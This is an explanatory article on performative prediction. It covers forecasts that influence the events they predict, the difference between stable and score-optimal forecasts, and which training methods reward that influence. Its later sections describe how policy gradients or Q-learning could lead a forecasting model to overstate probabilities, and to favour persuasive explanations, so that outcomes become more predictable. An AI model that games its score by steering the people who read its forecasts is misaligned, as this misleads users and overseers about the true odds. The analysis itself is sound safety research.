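# What training optimizes when a forecast's outcome resolves within the training episode

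## What changes when a forecast is scored on an outcome it can influence?

Performative prediction is the study of forecasts that affect the events they are about. A forecast of an election, a bank failure or a traffic jam can reach the voters, depositors or drivers whose behavior decides the outcome, and some of them will act on it. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this feedback made it impossible to forecast the economy with theory and statistics. In machine learning, a training process scores a model's forecasts against outcomes and then adjusts the model to score better. If the forecasts can influence the outcomes, the score can improve either because the model predicts more accurately or because its forecasts make events easier to predict.

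Election forecasts are a well-studied case. On the night of the 2018 US midterm elections, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight's live model drew biased inferences from partial vote counts, and at about 8:15 p.m. it gave Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. Their odds on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds briefly rose by 2 to 4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) treats the episode as evidence that traders act on published forecasts.

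The same authors used experiments to study how forecasts affect voting. In a survey of 4,151 people, respondents were more certain that the leading candidate would win when they saw the candidate's probability of winning than when they saw an estimate of the candidate's vote share. In a game that simulated elections, participants voted less often as the forecast moved away from 50:50. The proposed explanation is that a vote has a practical benefit only if it might decide the result, and a lopsided forecast makes that look unlikely.

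The direction of the effect is less clear. Westwood and colleagues found that forecast coverage tends to affect the leading candidate more, which would make a confident forecast partly self-defeating because some of the leader's supporters would stay at home. In CBS News' *Betting on Trump's influence?*, the political scientist Zachary Peskowitz described the opposite risk, that low odds discourage the trailing candidate's supporters and make the forecast self-fulfilling. Lee (2026), in *New Study Finds Prediction Markets Are Influencing Voters*, describes a survey in which market odds shifted voters' views of who was electable. According to Dagens PS's *Studie*, a Swedish report on that survey, nearly 2,000 Americans judged invented candidates for Congress. They named a candidate with market odds of 67% as the likely winner 10 percentage points more often than a candidate at 50%, and a candidate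 at 84% 20 points more often. These results concern beliefs about who will win, which may not change votes. A participant in a blog exchange, *about those claims that the election forecasts hurt the democrats in november* (2021), thought such feedback was plausible in primaries with many similar candidates but much less so in a two-party general election.

Influence is self-fulfilling when a higher forecast makes the event more likely, and self-defeating when it makes the event less likely. Both kinds occur outside politics. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. This is the leading example in *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that brought the problem into machine learning. When a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, it sends drivers there and the road fills up.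 Self-defeating influence is sometimes intended. Some US school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that they can help those students. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) takes this example from earlier work on predictions that determine interventions.

### The response function and its fixed points

When a model forecasts that an event will happen with probability p, the response function f gives the event's true probability, f(p), after the model makes that forecast. For an eclipse, f is constant because the forecast doesn't affect the probability. f rises with p when the forecast's influence is self-fulfilling and falls when it is self-defeating.

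Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which a newspaper's AI system publishes the probability of a run on a bank, and readers use the number to decide whether to withdraw their money. The response function is

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A published forecast of 30% reassures some depositors, and the true probability falls to about 25%. A forecast of 75% alarms them, and the true probability rises to about 77%. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are exactly right after they are published. Each is a fixed point, meaning that f(p) = p, where f(p) is the true probability after a forecast of p is published.

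Economists answered Morgenstern with fixed points, which are forecasts that remain correct after people respond to them. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that such a forecast exists if the response function is continuous, meaning it has no jumps. Suppose f(p) is the probability of an event when the public forecast is p. Since f(0) cannot be below 0 and f(1) cannot be above 1, a continuous f must satisfy f(p) = p for some p from 0 to 1. Without continuity, there may be no such point. For example, if an event is certain whenever the forecast is below one half and impossible otherwise, no forecast matches the resulting probability.

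Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, goes further and proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, by a standard based on statistical tests, however the predictions influence the data. The paper also shows that these accurate predictions are often undesirable. In the bank run example, a forecast of 90% is perfectly accurate, but issuing it means the bank will very probably fail.

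### Why honesty stops being the best policy

A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. Two standard rules are the Brier loss and the log score. The Brier loss is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The log score is log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) otherwise. Its negative is the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models. Because a low loss is equivalent to a high score, we use losses here for convenience.

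A scoring rule is proper if an honest forecast has the best expected score whenever the forecast cannot affect the event. It is strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. Both the Brier loss and the log score are strictly proper. To see what the condition involves, write the expected loss with two arguments, L(p, q), where p is the forecast and q is the probability of the event. For the log score, L(p, q) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). For the Brier loss, the proof that honesty is best takes two lines:

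L(p, q) = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not contain p, so the loss is lowest when p = q.

The second line fails once the forecast affects the event. The probability is then f(p), and the expected loss becomes

L(p, f(p)) = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The last term now depends on p. It measures how uncertain the event remains after the forecast has had its effect, and it shrinks as the event approaches certainty in either direction. The squared term still measures inaccuracy and is zero at every fixed point. In the bank example, the forecasts at the three fixed points are equally accurate, but the expected Brier loss is 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at 10% or 90%. The loss is therefore lower when the bank's fate is more predictable, and it is the same at the two predictable fixed points, even though the bank will probably survive at one and collapse at the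 other.

The failure does not depend on the Brier loss. Any proper rule guarantees that L(q, q) is no greater than L(p, q), where both forecasts are scored against the same probability q. For a forecaster that can influence the event, the relevant comparison is between L(p, f(p)) and L(p′, f(p′)), because the event's probability depends on the forecast. The definition of a proper rule does not cover that comparison.

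### Stable and optimal forecasts

Perdomo and colleagues built their framework for predictive models in general, such as a bank's model that rates thousands of applicants at once. The model has parameters θ, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. The distribution map D assigns to each θ the distribution of data that results when someone deploys that model. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment brings about:

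PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z sampled from D(θ),

where ℓ(z; θ) is the loss on one data point z. The parameters appear twice in this expression, once in the loss and once in the distribution. Perdomo and colleagues pull the two apart with what they call the decoupled performative risk, which evaluates one model on the data that another model brings about. Kehrenberg and colleagues use the same device in their survey and write the risk with separate arguments for the model and the distribution. The loss L(p, q) does the same job for a single forecast.

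Two definitions of a good model follow. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest expected loss on the data that it brings about, with those data held fixed. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, with each rival judged on the data that the rival itself would bring about. For a single forecast the definitions carry over directly:

| | Predictive model with parameters θ | Single forecast p |
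|---|---|---|
| Effect of deployment | distribution map D(θ) | response function f(p) |
| Performative risk | expected ℓ(z; θ) on D(θ) | L(p, f(p)) |
| Stable | θ* minimizes expected ℓ(z; θ) on D(θ*) | p* minimizes L(p, f(p*)) |
| Optimal | θ* minimizes expected ℓ(z; θ) on D(θ) | p* minimizes L(p, f(p)) |

In the condition for a stable forecast, f(p*) is a constant, so the two-line proof applies again. Under a strictly proper rule, the minimum lies at p = f(p*), so a forecast is performatively stable exactly when it is a fixed point, p* = f(p*), as Oesterheld and colleagues point out. The proof does not apply to the optimal forecast, because f(p) changes as p changes.

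Economists in the 1950s had little need for this distinction because they were predicting a quantity, and a prediction that equals the quantity has the lowest possible error, zero. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner attribute the gap between stability and optimality in machine learning to models that are too limited to predict everything perfectly. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the gap also arises for a single forecast that can take any value. This happens because a probability can be exactly right and still leave the outcome uncertain, and a forecast that influences the event can reduce that uncertainty.

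The two properties also take different information to verify. A developer can check that a deployed model is stable by collecting the outcomes and seeing whether any other model would have fitted them better. Checking that it is optimal requires knowing how outcomes would have responded to models that nobody deployed. A training process that finds the performative optimum therefore needs some information, direct or indirect, about how the outcome changes when the forecast changes.

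### When the outcome settles

Whether a training process has that information depends partly on timing. A training episode is a stretch of model output and its consequences that produces a single training signal, the number used to adjust the model. An episode may be as short as one forecast and its score, or long enough for a model to publish a forecast, carry out other tasks for a week and receive its score at the end. The event can settle at three points relative to the episode.

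The outcome may have been settled before the model produced its forecast. For example, a developer can train a model on historical questions, such as the results of last year's elections, while keeping the answers out of the model's input. No forecast can alter a past event, so the response function is constant, the expected loss is L(p, q) with a fixed q, and the model minimizes that loss by forecasting honestly.

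In within-episode resolution, the outcome settles after the model outputs its forecast and before the episode's training signal. The interval can be very short. In October 2025, users of the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket had bet $84,000 on which words people would say during an earnings call of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, closed the call by reading out a list of those words, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025). He told listeners that he had been tracking the market, according to DeFi Rate's *Coinbase CEO Says Earnings-Call Stunt Was ‘Fun’ After Triggering Prediction Markets*. The market was still open, and he settled it before the call ended. If a model had published a forecast on that question during the call and been scored afterwards, the score would have included any effect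 the forecast had on Armstrong.

That effect may have been zero. Armstrong reacted to the existence of the market, and it is not clear that different odds would have changed what he said. If not, f was constant in p and the forecast had no influence to exploit. Within-episode resolution therefore matters only if someone also reads the forecast and acts differently because of the number in it before the event settles. A forecast of tomorrow's temperature can resolve within an episode, but it doesn't affect the temperature, so f is constant.

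Finally, the event may resolve after the episode's training signal is computed, so the outcome is used only as data for the next model. This happens in repeated retraining, where a developer deploys a model, collects the outcomes, fits a new model to them as fixed data, and repeats. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, by Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, distinguishes updating a model's parameters from deploying the updated model. Only deployment shifts the data that arrive later. If the old model forecast p and the new one forecasts p′, the new model's expected loss in training is L(p′, f(p)). Since p has already influenced the outcome, training can only fit p′ to it. If this process converges, it converges to a stable forecast.

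The forecast being scored is also the one that influences the outcome only when the outcome resolves within the episode. The training signal is then a sample of L(p, f(p)). This suggests the thesis that in such cases, if a forecast can influence its outcome, training searches for the performative optimum. This is because training lowers the expected loss, which here is the performative risk, and the performative optimum is by definition the forecast with the lowest performative risk. If the thesis is right, a developer could tell from the timing alone whether a training process rewards influence as well as accuracy.

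Scoring a forecast on an outcome it can influence may not train the forecaster to use that influence. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a training setup that scores every forecast on an outcome the forecast helped to bring about. The forecast's influence affects the training signal, but each update treats the observed outcome as given, so training heads for a fixed point.

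## How does the forecast that retraining reaches differ from the one that scores best?

Suppose a website publishes the probability that a crowdfunding campaign will reach its target. Some people only back campaigns that look likely to succeed, so a higher forecast brings in more money. For campaigns of a certain kind, let the true probability of success after a forecast of p be

f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p.

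The slope of 0.4 measures the strength of the influence: raising the forecast by 10 percentage points raises the true probability by 4. The website scores its forecasts with the Brier loss, whose expected value, multiplied out, is

L(p, q) = p² − 2pq + q.

Suppose the website's first model gives these campaigns a 20% chance of success. Then 44% of them succeed. The website retrains on those outcomes, and the new model forecasts 44%. Backers respond to the higher number, and 53.6% of the next campaigns succeed. With further retraining, the forecasts are 53.6%, 57.4% and 59.0%, and they approach 60%. Since f(0.6) = 0.6, a 60% forecast is accurate, and retraining leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues call this retraining procedure repeated risk minimization.

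To find the forecast that scores best, we substitute f(p) for q before minimizing:

L(p, f(p)) = p² − 2p(0.36 + 0.4p) + 0.36 + 0.4p = 0.2p² − 0.32p + 0.36.

This performative risk is lowest at p = 0.8. After a forecast of 80%, the true probability is only 68%, so the best-scoring forecast overstates the campaign's chances by 12 percentage points. Its expected loss is 0.232, compared with 0.240 for the accurate forecast of 60%. At 60%, all the loss comes from the event's uncertainty, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. At 80%, the inaccuracy adds 0.12² = 0.0144, but the loss from uncertainty falls by more, to 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.2176. Even a forecast of 100% has the same expected loss as the accurate one, 0.24, because 76% of the campaigns then succeed.

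The example is a case of the biased coin that Perdomo and colleagues use to distinguish the stable forecast from the optimal one. Written relative to one half, as they do, f(p) = 1/2 + μ + ε(p − 1/2), where μ = 0.06 is the campaign's advantage after a neutral forecast of 50% and ε = 0.4 is the slope. The stable forecast lies μ/(1 − ε) above one half, or 10 points, and the optimal forecast lies μ/(1 − 2ε) above it, or 30 points. The formulas agree only when ε = 0.

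### What stronger influence does to the optimum

We can vary the strength of the influence and keep the fixed point at 0.6 by writing f(p) = 0.6 + ε(p − 0.6). The performative risk is then

(1 − 2ε)p² − (1.2 − 2.2ε)p + 0.6(1 − ε).

When the slope ε is below 1/2, the risk is an upward-opening parabola with its minimum at p = (0.6 − 1.1ε)/(1 − 2ε). This value of p rises with ε and reaches 1 at ε = 4/9. At ε = 1/2 the squared term vanishes and the risk falls linearly up to p = 1. At larger slopes the parabola opens downward, so the risk is lowest at one end of the range, and the best-scoring forecast is a claim of certainty wherever the fixed point lies.

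| Slope of f | Optimal forecast | True probability after it | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 58% | 61% | 0.239 |
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 0.2 | 63% | 61% | 0.239 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 0.232 |
| 4/9 | 100% | 78% | 0.222 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 0.200 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 96% | 0.040 |

Retraining leads to a forecast of 60%, with an expected loss of 0.240, in every row. When influence is self-defeating, as in the top row, a forecaster can lower that loss only a little, by understating the event's probability and so making the event slightly more likely. Self-fulfilling influence allows a much larger reduction, which grows steeply once the slope passes about 0.4.

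The bottom row shows why checking a forecast's accuracy can miss its influence. A forecast of 100% looks good when the event happens 96% of the time, but the same campaign would have had a 60% chance under the stable forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best-scoring forecast can differ from the stable one under any strictly proper score. When the response function's slope is just below 1, the optimal forecast can be almost 100 percentage points from the only fixed point.

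### Why retraining converges

In the crowdfunding example, each round of retraining multiplies the forecast's distance from the fixed point, 0.6, by the slope, 0.4. The forecast starts 0.4 below the fixed point, and the next three rounds leave it 0.16, 0.064 and 0.0256 below. Each round also closes 60% of the gap between any two forecasts, such as those of two websites with the same backers. A map that shrinks every distance by at least a fixed proportion is called a contraction. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a contraction has exactly one fixed point and that repeatedly applying the map converges to it from any starting point.

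Perdomo and colleagues extend the argument to models with many parameters. Their condition involves three numbers:

- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the model changes. If two deployed models differ by a distance d, the resulting data distributions differ by at most εd. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other.
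- The smoothness β limits how much the gradient of the loss changes when the data move. A shift of εd in the data changes the gradient by at most βεd.
- The strong convexity γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum. The sharper the curve, the less a change in the gradient moves the minimum: at most the size of that change divided by γ.

Two deployed models that differ by d therefore lead to retrained models that differ by at most (εβ/γ)d. Retraining is a contraction if this factor is below 1, which means ε < γ/β. For a single forecast under the Brier loss, β and γ both equal 2 and ε is the slope of f, which is 0.4, so the factor is also 0.4, the same as the rate in the example.

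Retraining may never settle if any one of the three requirements fails. Perdomo and colleagues construct examples of this in which the loss is convex but not strongly convex, the loss is not smooth, or the data are too sensitive to the model. A simple case of the last kind is f(p) = 1 − p. Starting from a forecast of 20%, retraining alternates between 80% and 20% forever, although a forecast of 50% would be accurate. When there are several fixed points, as in the bank-run example, the starting forecast determines where retraining ends up.

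Perdomo and colleagues also prove that when the loss is strongly convex and does not change too steeply, stable models and performatively optimal models are close to each other. A developer can then treat the two as nearly the same if influence is weak. But the gap grows quickly as influence increases. In the table, the two forecasts are 3 points apart at a slope of 0.2 and 20 points apart at 0.4.

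### Retraining under strong influence

The condition ε < γ/β covers only weak influence. Hardt (2026) examines stronger influence in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assuming that the average outcome is the sum of a stable signal, which doesn't depend on the model, and a part proportional to the model's prediction. In the crowdfunding example these are 0.36 and 0.4p. A straight-line response function for a probability cannot have a slope above 1, because f(p) must stay between 0 and 1, but other quantities have no such limit. For example, if a video platform promotes a video more when it predicts a longer watch time, viewers might watch for 1 + 2p minutes on average after a prediction of p minutes. Retraining from a prediction of zero then gives predictions of 1, 3, 7 and 15 minutes, and they keep growing.

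Hardt's remedy is regularization, a penalty on large predictions. Adding δp² to the squared loss divides each retrained prediction by 1 + δ. With δ = 2, the retraining map for the video becomes (1 + 2p)/3. Each round then shrinks the distance between any two predictions by a third, and retraining converges to a prediction of 1 minute. A large enough penalty makes retraining converge no matter how strong the self-fulfilling influence is.

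The resulting prediction is inaccurate, however. When the platform predicts 1 minute, viewers watch for 3, and in general the outcome is 1 + δ times the prediction. Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of alternatives by their stable signals, but not the absolute numbers. If clicks depend 90% on how prominently a platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, retraining still ends up ranking items by quality. This holds when influence is equally strong for all items. If it varies, a video whose viewers respond strongly to promotion gets a higher prediction under Hardt's formulas than an equally good video whose viewers do not.

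A ranking may be enough for a video platform, but a probability forecast is useful for its absolute value. In the crowdfunding example, retraining with a penalty of δ = 0.2 would lead to a forecast of 45%, after which 54% of campaigns would succeed. Oesterheld and colleagues reject regularization because a regularized score is no longer proper, so it rewards misstatement even when the forecast has no influence on the outcome. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) add in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that extra regularization can eliminate the equilibria that matter.

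Hardt also shows how to undo the bias. The developer can calculate the strength of the influence from three successive forecasts, because each change is a fixed multiple of the one before. The unregularized forecasts in our example were 0.2, 0.44 and 0.536. The second change divided by the first is 0.096/0.24 = 0.4, which is the slope. The stable signal is then 0.44 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.36, and the developer can calculate the stable forecast directly as 0.36/(1 − 0.4) = 0.6. The method fails if the public's response drifts between rounds, because the changes then reflect both the drift and the influence.

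The same two numbers are enough to calculate the performative optimum of 0.8. So when the response function is a straight line, two rounds of retraining produce enough information for a developer to exploit the forecast's influence, although retraining itself doesn't use that information.

### When no stable forecast exists

Hardt's analysis requires a response that varies smoothly with the prediction. Schools that use predictions to decide which students to help often use a cutoff instead. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites Wisconsin data in which the likelihood of graduation jumps at the cutoff. Such a jump can remove the fixed point.

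Their example, taken from Perdomo and colleagues, is the earlier case of an event that is certain when the forecast is at most one half and impossible when it is higher. Retraining on the latest outcomes makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1. The optimal forecast is one half, with a loss of 0.25, even though the event then always happens.

The alternation stops if the developer fits each new model to all past outcomes instead of the latest ones. If the first forecast is 0, the event happens and the next forecast is 1. The event then doesn't happen, so the next forecast is the average of the two outcomes, 1/2. The following forecasts are 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2 and 4/7, and they approach 1/2. The event happens in about half of the rounds, so the forecasts become accurate on average, even though each forecast completely determines the outcome of its round.

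Farina and Perdomo show that this is an instance of a general result. The regret of a learning algorithm is its total loss minus the total loss that the best single model would have had on the same outcomes. An algorithm has no regret if its average regret per round tends to zero. Farina and Perdomo prove that for any such algorithm, choosing at random among all the models it has produced is performatively stable in the limit, meaning that no single model would have done better on the outcomes this random choice brings about. The proof is short because regret, like stability, compares models on a fixed record of outcomes. The only remaining step is to show that the differences between sampled outcomes and their expected values average out.

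The theorem makes no assumption about how people respond to the predictions. It covers ordinary gradient descent with redeployment after every update, as long as the loss is convex. It also avoids the computational difficulty of finding a single stable model. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that, even with a quadratic loss and a straight-line shift in the data, finding one is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game once εβ/γ is slightly above 1. That task is unlikely to have an efficient algorithm. The difficulty arises in models with many parameters. For one probability and a continuous f, a developer can find a fixed point by repeatedly halving the interval in which f(p) − p changes sign.

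A random mixture offers a weaker guarantee than a single stable forecast because the individual forecasts in it may be badly wrong, although the mixture matches the outcomes over the whole record. The guarantee also depends on how one defines regret. Oesterheld and colleagues note that if one judges each rival model on the outcomes it would have caused, a no-regret learner converges to the performative optimum instead.

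### Why the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate

The derivative of the performative risk explains why the crowdfunding optimum is not a fixed point. For the Brier loss it is

2(p − f(p)) + (1 − 2p) f′(p),

where f′(p) is the slope of f at p. The accuracy term, 2(p − f(p)), is the change in loss with the outcomes held fixed. The influence term, (1 − 2p) f′(p), is the change in loss caused by shifting the outcomes. At a fixed point the accuracy term is zero. A fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 can therefore be optimal only if the influence term is also zero, which requires either p = 1/2 or a slope of exactly zero. At 60% in our example the influence term is −0.08, so a higher forecast lowers the loss. The loss keeps falling until 80%, where the accuracy term is 0.24 and the influence term is −0.24.

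Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the response function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no forecast that gives every outcome a nonzero probability is both optimal and a fixed point. This holds for any number of outcomes and any strictly proper score that is twice differentiable. They also show that an inaccurate forecast can score better than a fixed point even when the response function dampens the forecast's influence. Such a response function exists for every strictly proper score and every fixed point that gives all outcomes a nonzero probability.

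"Almost never" depends on which functions are considered. The theorem assumes that the value and slope of f vary continuously at random, which rules out functions with flat stretches. f has such stretches if the public ignores the forecast or reacts only when it crosses some threshold, and an accurate forecast there may well score best. The theorem therefore applies to events whose odds shift at least slightly with any small change in the forecast.

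### How large the error can be

Setting the derivative to zero also gives the size of the error. At an optimal forecast strictly between 0 and 1,

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − 1/2).

In our example this is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Oesterheld and colleagues use the relation to show that, under the Brier loss, the inaccuracy of an optimal forecast is at most the steepest slope of f times the forecast's distance from one half. If the steepest slope is below 1, the forecast's distance to the fixed point is at most that product divided by one minus the steepest slope, which here is 0.12/0.6 = 0.2. In the example, both quantities equal their bounds.

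A developer who knows only the slope can still bound the error at half the slope, because no probability is more than one half away from one half. When the slope is 0.4, the bound is 20 points. The error would reach this bound if the fixed point were at 67% instead of 60%, since the optimal forecast would be 100% and the true probability 80%. Oesterheld and colleagues searched over all fixed points for straight-line response functions and found that the bound was exact for slopes up to 0.5. For steeper slopes, the largest error shrinks because the forecast cannot exceed 100% and the true probability follows it more closely.

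With the log score, the optimal forecast in this example is about 73%. Once that forecast is made, the true probability is 65%, so the error is 8 points instead of 12. The forecast still exaggerates in the same direction. Some other scores reduce the error further.

To study events with more than two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 1,000 random worlds with five possible outcomes each, in which the true probabilities were a linear function of the forecast. They stopped 52 runs that had not finished after two minutes, which left 948. In each remaining world, they calculated the forecast with the best expected Brier score. Its mean inaccuracy, measured against the true probabilities it produced, was 0.100, and its mean distance from the fixed point was 0.152.

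These are straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities. Wrongly moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another produces an inaccuracy of 0.100. Our example has an inaccuracy of 0.17 on the same scale, which is worse than the average simulated world. Half of the simulated worlds had an inaccuracy below 0.076, but a minority with large errors raised the mean.

Inaccuracy had a correlation of 0.31 with the strength of the influence and 0.41 with the fixed point's distance from equal probabilities. This fits the formula for two outcomes, in which the error is the slope multiplied by the forecast's distance from one half. A forecaster gains most from exaggerating when the accurate forecast already favors some outcomes.

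The simulations show that substantial errors can occur without specially chosen response functions. They don't show how often such errors would occur in practice, because nobody knows how closely random linear functions resemble the responses of real voters or depositors. Oesterheld and colleagues also calculated the optimal forecasts directly, without training a model to find them.

### What each forecast costs its users

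A supplier can pay $75 to reserve materials for a campaign and will receive $100 if the campaign succeeds. The optimal forecast of 80% implies an expected profit of $5, but the true probability is 68%, so the supplier should expect to lose $7. With the stable forecast of 60%, the supplier would correctly decline.

The stable forecast is worse for its users only if they care about the score itself. Its expected loss is 0.008 higher than that of the best-scoring forecast, or about 3%. Detecting that difference from average scores, at two standard errors, would take about 5,500 independent outcomes for each forecast. By the same standard, about 60 outcomes would be enough to show that campaigns with a forecast of 80% succeed less often than that. At this strength of influence, the improvement in the score is therefore much harder to notice than the misstatement that produces it. At a slope of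 0.9, the improvement is easier to notice than the misstatement, because the score improves greatly and the misstatement is only 4 points.

Unlike the stable forecast, the optimal forecast needs correcting. A reader who knew the response function could do this by reading 80% as 68%. But if many backers did so, they would respond to 68% instead of 80%, and the response function they had used would no longer apply.

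Both forecasts raise the campaign's chance of success, which would be 56% after a neutral forecast of 50%. It would be 60% after the stable forecast and 68% after the optimal one. The campaign's organizers would welcome the extra 8 points, but if the event were a loan default, the better score would come from more defaults.

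## When does a training update take the forecast's influence into account?

When a campaign ends before the training signal is due, the score on its forecast reflects both the forecast's accuracy and its effect on backers. Training may still lead to either the accurate forecast of 60% or the best-scoring forecast of 80%, depending on how the training method turns scores into changes to the model. Some methods measure how the outcome changes with the forecast, and others treat the outcome as given.

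### The two terms of the gradient

Training usually lowers a loss by following its gradient, the list of the loss's derivatives with respect to the model's parameters. Let P_θ(y) be the probability of outcome y after someone deploys a model with parameters θ. The performative risk weights the loss on each outcome by that probability:

PR(θ) = Σ P_θ(y) ℓ(y; θ), summed over the outcomes y.

Both factors depend on θ, so the product rule gives two sums. Since ∇P_θ(y) = P_θ(y) ∇log P_θ(y), each sum is an average over the outcomes that the model brings about:

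∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(y; θ)] + E[ℓ(y; θ) ∇log P_θ(y)].

The first expectation is the accuracy term. The second is the influence term, which multiplies the loss on each outcome by the relative change in that outcome's probability. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) splits the gradient in the same way for continuous data, with integrals instead of sums.

For a single forecast of a yes-or-no event, a small rise in p moves probability from failure to success at the rate f′(p). Under the Brier loss, a success costs (1 − p)² and a failure costs p², so the influence term is

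f′(p) [(1 − p)² − p²] = (1 − 2p) f′(p).

In the crowdfunding example, a method that follows only the accuracy term settles at 60%, where that term is zero, while a method that follows both terms settles at 80%, where they cancel (0.24 and −0.24).

### Gradient descent with the outcome as a label

Suppose the website publishes a forecast p of 80%, waits for the campaign to end and records the outcome y as 1 or 0. It then adjusts the model by gradient descent on the loss (p − y)². The training software finds the derivative by backpropagation, which traces the calculation of the loss back to the model's parameters. Backpropagation follows the calculation through p but treats y as a constant, because y entered the program as a number from outside. The derivative of the loss with respect to p is therefore 2(p − y).

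After a forecast of 80%, this derivative is −0.4 if the campaign succeeds, which happens 68% of the time, and 1.6 if it fails. The average is 0.24, which equals the accuracy term. Because the average is positive, gradient descent lowers the forecast. At 60%, the two possible values are −0.8 and 1.2, and their average is zero, so the forecast stays there.

The forecast's influence did affect these numbers, since only 60% of the campaigns would have succeeded after a forecast of 60%, but it changed only how often each derivative occurred. Neither derivative reflects how those frequencies would change with a different forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues describe this as a difference in the order of averaging and differentiation. Gradient descent on sampled scores averages the gradients of individual scores, whereas finding the performative optimum requires the gradient of the average score.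 The two are not equal when the forecast affects the outcome.

Training therefore doesn't necessarily optimize for the performative optimum, even when the outcome resolves within the episode. Treating the outcome as a label has the same effect as applying a stop-gradient to it, which means that gradients are calculated as if the outcome were constant. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this is still true when one forecast is scored against a whole batch of outcomes. However, they warn that a search over training settings can take the forecast's influence into account if it selects learners by their scores.

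In the bank-run example, gradient descent on sampled scores moves any starting forecast below 60% to the fixed point at 10%, and any starting forecast above 60% to the fixed point at 90%. The fixed point at 60% is unstable because the slope of f there is 1.225, which is greater than 1. When the forecast is slightly above 60%, the true probability is higher than the forecast, so training raises the forecast further.

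### Policy gradients and Q-learning

A policy gradient works with a model that samples its forecasts, as a language model does when it writes out a percentage. Training records the score as a single number, the reward, and makes the sampled output more likely if the reward is high. It usually subtracts a baseline first, an estimate of the typical reward, so outputs with below-average rewards become less likely. None of these steps requires the score's derivative. A forecast that scores well because it made success more likely gains as much probability as one that scores equally well through accuracy alone.

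Suppose the model forecasts 60% for half of the campaigns and 80% for the other half. The average losses are 0.240 and 0.232, respectively, so on average the updates make the 80% forecast more common. In general, the expected reward of a forecast p is −L(p, f(p)), and its gradient contains both terms. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that policy gradients optimize for the performative optimum. The argument also covers influence through the rest of the output. If the website publishes the model's explanation along with an 80% forecast, a policy gradient will also favor explanations that attract more backers.

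Q-learning reaches the same result by estimating the average score of each possible forecast and choosing the forecast with the highest estimate. If the website tried forecasts at random and averaged the losses, it would find 0.240 at 60%, 0.234 at 70%, 0.232 at 80%, 0.234 at 90% and 0.240 at 100%. It would choose 80%, which has the lowest average loss. These averages include the forecast's influence because each comes from campaigns whose backers saw that forecast.

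### Simulators

A developer who has a simulator of the backers can backpropagate through it, so that the derivative includes the outcome's response to the forecast. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (Cyffers, Atif and colleagues, 2024) gives this derivative for outcomes that are a known function of the model's parameters and random noise. The term for the forecast's influence is the derivative of the loss with respect to the outcome, multiplied by the derivative of the outcome with respect to the parameters.

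A simulator that ends with a random yes-or-no draw can drop the influence term from the gradient again. Suppose the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and records a success if the number is below f(p). A tiny change in p almost never changes the result, so backpropagation computes a derivative of zero for the outcome. The developer can avoid this by having the simulator output the probability f(p) and calculating the expected loss from it.

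Where backpropagation through a simulator works, it can be far less noisy than methods that use only scores. Cyffers and colleagues compare the two on a problem where a model predicts the mean of normally distributed data that shift with the prediction. Under their formulas, for an accurate 100-dimensional prediction, the score-based estimate of the influence term has about 2,650 times the variance of the simulator-based estimate, or 51 times with the best constant baseline.

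### Historical questions

None of these methods produces an influence term on a historical question, because f is constant and f′(p) is zero. Treutlein and Hudson argue in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that a model trained on historical data may learn how the world works and match its predictions to that knowledge without learning to influence outcomes, because doing so brings no advantage in training. This argument concerns what training rewards, and a trained model may still pursue a different objective on new questions, as Oesterheld and colleagues note.

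### Comparing outputs with their own outcomes

In all of these cases, an update takes the forecast's influence into account if and only if it compares outputs that each received their own outcome.

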